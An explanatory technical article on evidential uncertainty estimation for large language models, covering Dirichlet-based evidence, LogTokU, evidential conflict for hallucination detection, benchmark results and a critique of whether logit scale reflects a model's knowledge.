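# Evidential uncertainty estimation for large language models

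## What does evidence add to a language model's probabilities?

Evidential uncertainty estimation is a family of methods for judging how far to trust a language model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next. Evidential methods add a second quantity, evidence, which represents the amount of support behind those probabilities. The approach began with image classifiers, in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018), which trained a network to output evidence for each class. Some methods for language models, such as LogTokU, calculate evidence from the raw scores of a trained model. Others, such as the one in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025), fine-tune the model with a special loss so that it outputs evidence itself.

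The practical motive is to detect hallucinations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as content that is factually wrong or not grounded in the context provided. If a news article reports 12 injuries and a model's summary gives 20, the summary contains a hallucination. So does an answer that dates the first Moon landing to 1971. Kang and colleagues link hallucination to missing knowledge, because a model is more likely to make something up when it has to produce text about a subject it has learned little about. If they are right, a good measure of missing knowledge would flag many hallucinations before anyone relied on them.

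### Logits, softmax and a probability of 0.377

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit z, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

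The software then picks the next token on the basis of these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces LogTokU, gives the example of two tokens with logits 20 and 18. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities, because adding ten to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides each exponential by their sum.

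That loss is harmless when choosing a token, but it matters when the top probability is used to judge how far to trust an answer. Ma and colleagues show this with LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta. When asked to name an American president, the model gave the most likely first token of the name, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377, because many correct names shared the probability. When asked about the future of the universe, which physics has not settled, it gave a very high top probability, which they attribute to the model having learned only one hypothesis. Judged by top probability, the answer about the universe would therefore seem more trustworthy than the president's name.

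A language model's top probability can be low either because the model lacks knowledge or because there are several good answers. Ordinary classifiers rarely have this ambiguity because their classes exclude one another. A handwritten digit, for example, can't be both a 3 and an 8. A language model's classes are tokens, and several tokens can be suitable at once.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The ambiguity corresponds roughly to the old distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the aleatoric kind with a coin flip, for which even the best possible model can offer only probabilities. Its epistemic example is whether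 the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as evenly split as over the coin, but a dictionary would tell them the answer. In language tasks, Kang and colleagues count a question with several equally valid answers as aleatoric, which includes the president example. When a model trained mainly on English has difficulty with a language that has few texts, they count this as epistemic.

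*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out that a single coin can involve both kinds of uncertainty. After a handful of flips, an observer cannot tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one. After a thousand flips, the observer has a good estimate of the bias, but the next flip is as random as before. The best estimate of the probability of heads may well be 50% in both cases, but that number alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

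The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the word "reducible" blurry. In one of their examples, two classes overlap and no amount of data of the same kind can separate them, but measuring a second feature does. Adding detail to a prompt has the same effect for language models, since "name a president" has dozens of right answers and "name the president who took office in 2009" has one. Authors also use the labels differently. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) classifies uncertainty about whether a die is loaded as aleatory, while noting that enough throws would reduce it, whereas *Tracing Uncertainty* classifies uncertainty about a coin's unknown bias as epistemic. *Position* (2025), a critique of the dichotomy as applied to language-model agents, describes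 a case in which only two candidate models remain and each assigns all probability to its own prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is then maximal under definitions based on disagreement between the candidates, but close to zero under definitions based on how many candidates remain. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that a score measures epistemic uncertainty without knowing which definition is meant.

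### From evidence to a Dirichlet distribution

Evidential methods address the coin problem by using a distribution over probabilities. For a question with K options, a softmax output is one set of probabilities, p = (p₁, …, p_K). A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to every such set. It has a positive parameter αₖ, called a concentration, for each option k, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ raised to the power αₖ − 1. When every concentration equals 1, all sets of probabilities are equally plausible. When the concentrations are large, the density is concentrated around one set.

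The concentrations come from the evidence e, a non-negative number for each option. Sensoy and colleagues set out the whole chain:

- concentration: αₖ = eₖ + 1
- total strength: S = α₁ + … + α_K
- expected probability of option k: αₖ / S
- belief mass of option k: eₖ / S
- uncertainty mass: u = K / S

The belief masses and the uncertainty mass always sum to one. The belief masses add up to Σeₖ / S and the uncertainty mass is K / S, so the total is (Σeₖ + K) / S, which equals one because S is defined as Σeₖ + K. In the paper's example, a ten-class problem has a belief mass of 0.8 on the first class and none on the others. The uncertainty mass is therefore 0.2, so S is 10 / 0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40.

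This approach comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, in which belief can be assigned to a set of options as well as to single ones. Belief assigned to the set of all options means "I do not know". Jøsang drew on that theory in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* to develop subjective logic, a calculus of opinions that explicitly include uncertainty. Subjective logic maps each opinion to a Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues then trained a neural network to produce these opinions.

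The table works through four cases with three options each.

| Evidence | S | Expected probabilities | Belief masses | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.5 |
| (1000, 1000, 1000) | 3003 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.001 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 13 | 0.85, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.77, 0, 0 | 0.23 |

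Evidence of (1, 1, 1) and evidence of (1000, 1000, 1000) both give each option a probability of one third, but the uncertainty mass is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. Under the Dirichlet distribution, the standard deviation of each option's probability is about 0.18 in the first case and below 0.01 in the second. Ma and colleagues describe much the same pair of cases, in which a question appears in a model's training data either three times, with three different answers, or 3,000 times, with answers that fall into the same three groups. The last row of the table resembles their cosmology question. It has the highest top probability of the four rows, but its uncertainty mass is more than two hundred times that of the third row.

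In theory, evidence adds information that probabilities lack, but less than it may seem. High evidence spread over three options is consistent with a question that has three good answers. It is also consistent with a question that has one good answer but on which the training texts contradict each other, such as by giving three different birth years for the same person, each repeated a thousand times. Jøsang and colleagues distinguish vacuity, which is a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which is conflict within it. The uncertainty mass measures only vacuity, so a low value rules out a lack of evidence but doesn't indicate whether the evidence is any good.

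The numbers also depend on conventions. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace the "+ 1" to two choices by Sensoy and colleagues, who made every option equally likely at the start and set the prior's total weight, W, to the number of options. Subjective logic does not require that weight. The uncertainty mass is W divided by the sum of W and the total evidence, so with W = 1 the evidence (1, 1, 1) would yield 0.25 instead of the usual 0.5. Under the usual convention, a total evidence of 40 leaves an uncertainty mass of 0.2 with ten options but about 0.05 with two, so it makes little sense to compare raw values across tasks with different numbers of options.

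Epistemic uncertainty can also be calculated from such a distribution without using the uncertainty mass. Kang and colleagues describe a Bayesian split based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is epistemic. For the evidence (1, 1, 1), the total is 1.10 (in natural logarithms) and the aleatoric part is 0.95, which leaves about 0.15, or 14% of the total. For (1000, 1000, 1000), the remainder is roughly 0.0003. Both measures of epistemic uncertainty fall as evidence increases, but they give quite different values for (1, 1, 1).

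All of this assumes that a network's evidence behaves like a count of observations, which the algebra cannot establish. For a real coin, evidence is the number of flips. Gao and colleagues say that a network's evidence can also be interpreted as a number of observations, but the network computes it from its weights without counting anything. Whether it behaves like a count must be tested empirically, and the answer may differ between methods.

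### Three jobs for an uncertainty score

Researchers test such scores on three different jobs, and results are easy to misread when the jobs run together.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Li and colleagues note that fine-tuned language models are often overconfident, particularly after training on small datasets. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, answers are grouped by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each group are averaged, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 45 answers in the first group (75%) and 22 in the second (55%) are right, the gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

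In error detection, an uncertainty score only has to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Hallucination detection is usually a form of error detection. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.7 and 0.4, and three right answers have uncertainties of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

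A score that detects errors can support abstention, declining to answer when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the idea to 1970 work on classifiers with a "reject option". Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right. If it declines the three most uncertain ones, two of which it would have got wrong, it gets six of the other seven right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to 86%, but it also declines one question it would have got right.

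The remaining job is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or task than the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on school science questions might receive a question about contract law. Researchers often report AUROC here too, but the positive cases are unfamiliar questions, whether or not the model answers them correctly. An AUROC of 0.9 for detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore does not imply an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting errors.

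A model can do well on calibration and badly on error detection, or the reverse. A model that states 70% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors, so its AUROC for detecting them is 0.5. Another model, also right 70% of the time, might give 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is almost 29 points when all the answers are in one group.

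Experiments support the same conclusion, although Sensoy and colleagues reported that their evidential classifier was far better than its Bayesian rivals at recognising out-of-distribution images. Gao and colleagues cite later work in which the same basic method was appropriately less confident on hard images near the boundary between classes but remained highly confident on out-of-distribution ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) made the broadest comparison, testing Bayesian, evidential and other estimators on a range of uncertainty tasks using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. None of the approaches produced a pair of scores that cleanly separated one source of uncertainty from another, and the best estimator depended on the task. These experiments used images, and results for language models might differ. Still, it would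 be unwise to take a good ECE as a sign that a model can recognise unfamiliar questions.

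## How is evidence read from a finished model?

An ordinarily trained language model outputs logits but has no separate output for evidence. LogTokU treats the logits as the evidence. It needs no extra training, and it needs no repeated sampling because the model already computes logits for each token it writes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which sorts uncertainty methods by the part of the model they use, places LogTokU among the closed-form scores, which a formula computes directly from the output for one token. The same group includes P(True), the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when judging an answer.

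### From logits to a reliability score

Ma and colleagues give the calculation in the May 2025 version of their paper, now titled *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*. For each token the model writes, there are four steps:

1. Keep the K largest logits and use them as the concentrations of a Dirichlet distribution, so that αₖ = zₖ. Their sum is the total strength S.
2. Calculate the aleatoric uncertainty, AU = −Σₖ (αₖ / S) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(S + 1)].
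3. Calculate the epistemic uncertainty, EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1).
4. Multiply the two and change the sign to get the token's reliability, R = −AU × EU.

The AU formula gives the average entropy under the Dirichlet distribution, which is the aleatoric part of the entropy split that Kang and colleagues describe. AU is near zero when one concentration is much larger than the rest, and it approaches ln K when all the concentrations are large and similar. In the formula, ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The difference between its values at two positive whole numbers is a sum of fractions. For example, ψ(13) − ψ(6) = 1/6 + 1/7 + … + 1/12, which is about 0.82.

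EU is the uncertainty mass that Sensoy and colleagues defined, with logits in place of evidence. It simplifies to 1 / (1 + the average of the kept logits), so it depends only on their average and not on how they differ from one another. The AU and EU formulas are slightly inconsistent, because AU uses the logits as concentrations while EU uses them as evidence and adds the usual 1 to each, but this has little effect on the results.

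Most of the vocabulary has to be left out because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unsuitable. Ma and colleagues considered keeping every positive logit and setting the negative ones to zero, but they regard the very low logits as noise. Suppose, for example, that three suitable tokens have logits of 20, 19 and 18, and 10,000 unsuitable ones have logits of 0.1. The unsuitable tokens contribute 1,000 to the total, while the suitable ones contribute 57. EU is about 0.90 for the whole set but would be 0.05 for the three suitable tokens alone.

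The choice of K still affects EU after this filtering. If the next seven logits in the example were all 1, keeping ten tokens instead of three would raise EU from 0.05 to 0.14 without any change in the model.

### The same probabilities with different evidence

The table compares two tokens with the same gaps between their three largest logits. The probabilities come from a softmax over those three logits alone.

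| Top three logits | Softmax probabilities | AU | EU | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 3) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| (20, 19, 18) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.05 | −0.054 |

For the lower logits, (5, 4, 3), EU is 3 / (6 + 5 + 4) = 0.20. For the higher ones, it is 3 / (21 + 20 + 19) = 0.05. AU for the lower logits is the weighted sum (5/12 × 0.82) + (4/12 × 1.02) + (3/12 × 1.27), or about 1.00. The product AU × EU is nearly four times as large for the lower logits, so LogTokU rates that token as less reliable, whereas softmax gives both sets of logits the same probabilities. The reciprocal, 1 / (AU × EU), would rank the tokens the same way, with reliabilities of about 5.0 and 18.5.

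AU changes even when the softmax probabilities are identical, because softmax depends on the differences between logits, while the expected probabilities of a Dirichlet distribution depend on their ratios. These expected probabilities are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 for the lower logits and 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 for the higher ones, and neither set matches the probabilities with which the model picks the next token. As logits rise together, their ratios approach one, and AU approaches its maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. Logits of 25, 20 and 20 give the leading token a softmax probability of 0.99, yet AU is still 1.08. A high AU therefore doesn't always mean that several tokens have similar chances of being picked.

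### Four combinations of high and low uncertainty

Ma and colleagues sort tokens into four cases by whether AU and EU are high or low. The table uses their labels, but its logits are invented to show how each case can arise with K = 3.

| Case | Logits | Top softmax probability | AU | EU | AU × EU | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High AU, high EU | (2, 2, 2) | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.32 | "I do not know" |
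| Low AU, high EU | (6, 1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.17 | "Lack knowledge, but I suggest" |
| Low AU, low EU | (30, 1, 1) | above 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 | "I am sure" |
| High AU, low EU | (20, 20, 20) | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | "I know more than one answer" |

Probability alone would merge these into two groups, one with a top probability of 0.33 and one with a top probability near 1.

The paper illustrates the cases with an answer from LLaMA-2-Chat about non-prescription drugs for people with diabetes. When the model recommended chromium, a metal, both uncertainties were high, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a lack of relevant knowledge. When it repeated the drug name "Glucomannan", AU was low and EU was high. They interpret this as the model having little knowledge, but the earlier text making the next token obvious. Both uncertainties were low for "has been" in "has been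 shown to", because the wording is fixed. A comma had high AU and low EU, because many other tokens would have fitted in its place.

The question about American presidents from the same paper also has high AU and low EU. Ma and colleagues attribute such cases to training, where learning one correct answer lowers the probability of the others. When a training text names Obama, the update raises the probability of "Barack" and lowers that of "George". A text that names Washington has the opposite effect.

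These examples are easy to follow but are weak evidence, because they come from one response and "high" and "low" are relative to that response. To sharpen the contrast in their illustration, Ma and colleagues set every value below the response's average to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. When a word consisted of several tokens, they gave it the highest uncertainty among those tokens.

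The low-AU, high-EU case is the hardest to interpret. The paper's question about the future of the universe is an example, and Ma and colleagues say that such tokens carry some risk. But in question answering they count this case as reliable, because the model lacks knowledge but can still tell what an appropriate answer would be. They count only tokens with high AU and high EU as unreliable. The product AU × EU is a compromise, because it puts the invented (6, 1, 1) token between the clearly bad case and the two good ones. However, a model that has learned a single wrong answer from a few texts could also show low AU and high EU, and multiplying the two would make its error look less serious.

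### From tokens to a whole answer

A user usually wants to know whether an answer is reliable, and most of the tokens in an answer have little to do with that. Ma and colleagues therefore average R over only the least reliable tokens in the response. (They use the letter K for the number of these tokens as well as for the number of logits, though the two are separate settings.)

How well the score works depends heavily on how many tokens it includes. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had an AUROC of 0.66 when the score used only the least reliable token, 0.80 with the 25 least reliable tokens, and 0.69 with all of them. Including every token did more harm than would be expected from Ma and colleagues' argument that LogTokU naturally handles unimportant tokens, such as commas, by treating them as having several good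 alternatives. With all tokens included, LogTokU was only 0.3 percentage points ahead of ordinary entropy, so much of its advantage depends on picking out the worst tokens.

The form of the token score matters once scores are averaged over a response. Suppose one response has two tokens with AU × EU of 0.20 each, and another has tokens with 0.05 and 0.45. The average of −AU × EU is −0.20 for the first response and −0.25 for the second, so the first looks more reliable. With the reciprocal, 1/(AU × EU), the averages are 5.0 and 11.1, so the second looks more reliable because its low-uncertainty token outweighs its high-uncertainty one. The negative product is the safer choice for detecting hallucinations, where a single wrong name or date can spoil an answer.

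Ma and colleagues do not settle how to compare a sentence whose words are all slightly uncertain with one that has a single extremely uncertain word. They suspect that averaging uncertainty across the words may not be the best method. They use only epistemic uncertainty (EU) for a different task, deciding whether a model should offer a second answer.

### Models that do not reveal their logits

LogTokU doesn't need the model's weights or internal activations, but it does need the logits, which most commercial models do not provide. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes training an accessible proxy model to reproduce the commercial model's responses. To score a response, the method runs the prompt and the response through the proxy, keeps the K largest logits at each token and sets any negative ones to zero. It then uses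 the results as Dirichlet concentrations, much as LogTokU does.

This evidence comes from the proxy, so it is informative about the hidden model only if the two lack knowledge of the same things. Matching responses doesn't guarantee that, since a proxy could learn to give the hidden model's answer with far less evidence for it. Ma and colleagues say that their method, LogTokU, fails on distilled models, which are trained to copy a larger model's output probabilities, because the copying loses the strength of evidence. A proxy trained by distillation may have the same defect, depending on what it learns to copy.

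### Conflict among a model's internal features

Logits are sums of many smaller contributions, and the sum can hide conflicts among them. In *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine these contributions in vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. Such a model might describe an object that isn't in the picture or mistake how two people in it are related.

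Just before it computes the logits, the model represents its input as a list of numbers called features. For each token, the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight and adds the products to get the token's logit. Following an interpretation of neural networks by Thierry Denœux, Huang and colleagues treat each product as a separate piece of evidence, which supports the token if the product is positive and the set of all other tokens if it is negative.

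Each piece of evidence becomes a simple mass function, the most basic kind of belief in Dempster–Shafer theory. Evidence of weight w assigns a belief of 1 − exp(−w) to the token if it supports that token, or to the set of all other tokens if it counts against it. The remaining exp(−w) goes to the whole vocabulary to represent ignorance. A weight of 1 gives a belief of 0.63, and a weight of 3 gives 0.95.

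Dempster's rule then combines the pieces. In general this is very expensive, since the number of possible sets of tokens grows exponentially with the vocabulary. Simple mass functions avoid most of the cost because pieces of evidence for the same set combine by adding their weights. The method first adds up all the weights for each token and, separately, all the weights against it. It then merges the supporting evidence for all tokens into one mass function, m⁺, and the opposing evidence into another, m⁻. The conflict κ between them is

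κ = Σ m⁺(B) × m⁻(C), summed over all sets B and C that have no token in common.

Suppose the only evidence concerns the token "cat", with a weight of 1 for it and 1 against it. The conflict, κ, is 0.63 × 0.63, or 0.40. If both weights are 3, κ is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. The net weight is zero in both cases, so the logit is the same, even though the features conflict much more in the second. Each token in the response has its own κ, and the largest is the score for the whole response.

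This score differs from LogTokU's EU partly because κ is closer to dissonance than to vacuity, in the terms of Jøsang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues expect a lack of information to show up as conflict too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If every weight were zero, κ would also be zero, so a model with no evidence would appear to have no problem.

The other difference is in how the methods treat the overall level of the logits. The same softmax probabilities are compatible with many ways of dividing the evidence among the features. Huang and colleagues choose the one that commits to the least by minimizing the sum of the squared weights of evidence. To do this, they subtract each feature's average weight across the vocabulary from each of its weights in the last layer. This removes whatever the feature adds equally to every token's logit, whereas LogTokU keeps that shared part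 and counts it as evidence.

### Results on PRE-HAL

Huang and colleagues tested the conflict score on PRE-HAL, a benchmark they built for the purpose. Each item has an image, a question with two to four possible answers, the correct answer and a label for the type of hallucination it may provoke. The items test either perception or reasoning, and they cover single objects, whole scenes and relations between objects. Most items came from four existing benchmarks, and the team converted yes-or-no questions to multiple choice. They also added unfamiliar material by pairing ordinary photographs with biomedical terms or odd compounds such as "sand monkey". Human evaluators checked every item.

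LLaVA-v1.5 hallucinated on 24% of the questions, mPLUG-Owl2 on 23% and mPLUG-Owl3 on 14%. The rates were higher for reasoning about relations, at 49%, 50% and 20%. Although mPLUG-Owl3 made the fewest errors, it was the most poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 48 points against 19 for mPLUG-Owl2.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinations. Semantic entropy and self-consistency both require several sampled answers. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers differ in meaning, and self-consistency is based on how often the most common answer appears.

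| Score | Answers needed | LLaVA-v1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 | mPLUG-Owl3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential conflict | one | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Length of the answer | one | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Predictive entropy | one | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | one | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Semantic entropy | several | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Self-consistency | several | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

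Huang and colleagues report that evidential conflict beat the best single-answer baseline by 4, 10 and 7 percentage points. In all three cases that baseline was answer length, which is a weak one. Self-consistency, which requires generating several answers, did clearly better than evidential conflict on two of the models and was one point behind on mPLUG-Owl2.

The probability-based baselines are also suspiciously weak. The sum of log-probabilities has an AUROC of 0.24 on LLaVA-v1.5, far worse than guessing, so the score is informative but its direction is reversed. Flipping its sign would give 0.76 on LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.75 on mPLUG-Owl3, well above evidential conflict on both. Since a sum of log-probabilities normally rises with confidence, the low figures may reflect a missing minus sign. That would not explain why predictive entropy, which should rise with uncertainty, also fell below 0.5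 on two models. Until someone explains these figures, the comparison doesn't show that conflict among features is better than ordinary probabilities.

Evidential conflict did best on questions about whole scenes, with AUROCs of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.69. It still outperformed the single-answer baselines when Huang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and when they tried LLaVA models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. In practice, however, it would miss most hallucinations. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers, it caught 18% of the hallucinations from LLaVA-v1.5, 21% from mPLUG-Owl2 and 16% from mPLUG-Owl3.

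## Does a large logit mean that the model knows?

LogTokU depends on the overall level of a model's logits. For example, raising logits of 20 and 18 to 30 and 28 lowers the epistemic uncertainty (EU) from 0.050 to 0.033. The main objection to the method is that ordinary training does not favor one level over another.

### Why the loss ignores the level

Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. If y is the correct token, the loss is

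L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding a constant c to every logit lowers the first term of the loss by c and raises the second by c, so two models whose logits differ only by such a constant have the same loss on every training text.

The gradient, which determines how training changes each logit, has the same blind spot. Its entry for token k is

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to one and so do the yₖ, so the entries of the gradient sum to zero. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second token is correct. The gradient is (0.67, −0.76, 0.09). Subtracting it from the logits gives 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09, which still add up to 3. The correct token has gained exactly what the other two have lost.

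Doubling logits of 20 and 18 to 40 and 36 raises the top probability from 0.88 to 0.98, so the loss constrains the gaps between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. The word "scale" can refer to either change.

### The reply from LogTokU's authors

Ma and colleagues accept that adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they argue that gradient descent constrains the scale of the logits in practice. They draw on evidential deep learning. No dataset contains the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty for each input, so evidential training starts by assuming that the network is uncertain about everything. One part of the loss rewards correct classification and another keeps the evidence low, so evidence should grow only where the network is confident.

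They argue that cross-entropy does the same thing implicitly, because it can be rewritten as

L = −log [(z_y + 1) / Σⱼ(zⱼ + 1)] + C

C = −(z_y + 1) + log(z_y + 1) − log Σⱼ(zⱼ + 1) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + 1)

The first term of L is a typical evidential classification loss. Ma and colleagues call C the "logits constrainer" and say that it penalizes shifts in the logits.

The identity is correct, but we can't infer anything about the level from it. The evidential term expands to −log(z_y + 1) + log Σⱼ(zⱼ + 1), and C contains the same two expressions with opposite signs, so they cancel and leave ordinary cross-entropy with 1 added to every logit. The table shows the two parts when the first of two tokens is correct.

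| Logits | Evidential term | Constrainer C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 18) | 0.644 | −0.517 | 0.127 |
| (30, 28) | 0.660 | −0.533 | 0.127 |

In this example, shifting the logits up lowers the constrainer and raises the evidential term by the same amount. The rewriting would also work with any positive function in place of zⱼ + 1, including one that shrinks as the logit grows. By the same reasoning, small logits would then count as evidence.

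The paper's appendix gives a second argument, a theorem that total evidence grows during training. The theorem covers one step of gradient descent with learning rate η and assumes that the correct token's logit is among the K largest. That logit gains η(1 − p_y), and each of the other top-K logits loses η times its token's probability. The total therefore rises by η times the combined probability of the tokens outside the top K. If the top K hold 99% of the probability, the total rises by only 0.01η, and if K covers the whole vocabulary, it doesn't rise. If the correct token is outside the top K, the total falls, even though the model has the most to learn in this case.

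The proof also assumes that logits can change independently. If they could, softmax would lose no information. The average logit over the vocabulary would stay at its starting value, so a logit could be high only by being far above that average. The full set of probabilities would also reveal this, because softmax preserves the differences between logits. In Ma and colleagues' example of a question that appears in training 3 or 3,000 times, the logits of its three answers would be higher after 3,000 appearances, but the model would also assign less probability to every other token. The overall level of the logits can add information only if something else in training affects it.

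### What could connect logits to experience

In a real network, logits don't change independently. Each is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are the same in every context. A training step on one sentence therefore changes the logits for many others, and their average can drift even though the loss doesn't depend on it. Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so discourages very large logits. A normalization layer before the output usually limits the size of the features too. Under these constraints, familiar text may end up with higher logits than unfamiliar text.

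LogTokU's first author took roughly this position in a later paper, *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper accepts that cross-entropy does not fix the scale of logits and attributes their usefulness to initialization and regularization. It also cites work on out-of-distribution detection in which familiar inputs had significantly higher logits than unfamiliar ones.

None of these mechanisms guarantees a link, and weight decay might even work against one. A component shared by all the output weights doesn't affect the loss, so decay could gradually remove it and leave the average logit near zero in every context. The differences between logits would then determine their level, as in the idealized case.

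Ma and colleagues report that their own method, LogTokU, fails on distilled models. The gradient in distillation is p − q, where q is the larger model's probabilities, and its entries also sum to zero. If distillation loses the strength of evidence, as Ma and colleagues say, a model can learn good probabilities without learning a meaningful level. Whether the level is meaningful in a given model has to be tested, and may depend on how its developers trained it.

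### A Dirichlet distribution with the wrong average

Even if the level of the logits were meaningful, they would be odd Dirichlet concentrations, because the mean of the resulting distribution is not the model's actual prediction. For logits of (5, 4, 3), the Dirichlet mean gives the top token a probability of 0.42, while softmax gives it 0.67. The entropy is 1.08 for the Dirichlet mean and 0.83 for softmax, so LogTokU describes a less certain prediction than the one the model makes.

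Exponentiating the logits would correct the average. The concentrations would be about 148, 55 and 20, which give the top token an average probability of 0.67. But the total strength would become much more sensitive to adding a constant to every logit, which has no effect on the model's behaviour. Adding 1 would multiply the total strength by 2.7, and adding 10 would multiply it by about 22,000.

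LogTokU's linear version is less sensitive, but adding a constant to every logit can still reverse its judgements. The table shows the product of aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and EU for two tokens before and after adding 10 to every logit.

| Top three logits | Top softmax probability | AU × EU | AU × EU after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.077 |
| (5, 4, 3) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.072 |

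The shift changes which token is rated less reliable, from the second to the first. If the logits shifted by the same amount in every context, ranking tokens by EU alone would give the same order, but the EU values would still change. A threshold chosen for one model therefore may not suit another, and a lower average EU doesn't show that one model knows more. A model could even have negative logits for its best tokens and write the same text, but the LogTokU formulas would then not give a valid Dirichlet distribution.

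The number of logits kept makes such comparisons even harder. Ma and colleagues test different values of K, but K changes only how many tokens they average over in a response, so the test doesn't show how sensitive the evidence is to the number of logits.

### Do raw logits find errors that probabilities miss?

*Semantic Energy* samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and uses the negative average logit of the tokens in a group as its uncertainty. The paper includes a test on questions for which all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answers are right or wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. With Qwen3-8B, the logit score had an AUROC of 0.67 on the Chinese dataset CSQA and 0.62 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. With ERNIE-21B-A3B, it was 0.59 and 0.66.

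Raw logits therefore carry some information about whether an answer is correct, but probabilities may carry the same information. A token's logit equals its log-probability plus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and only the second term changes when all the logits shift by the same amount. Because the log-probability is part of the logit, a high probability alone tends to make a token's logit high. The experiments compared raw logits only with semantic entropy, not with the average log-probability of the same tokens, which would be the obvious baseline.

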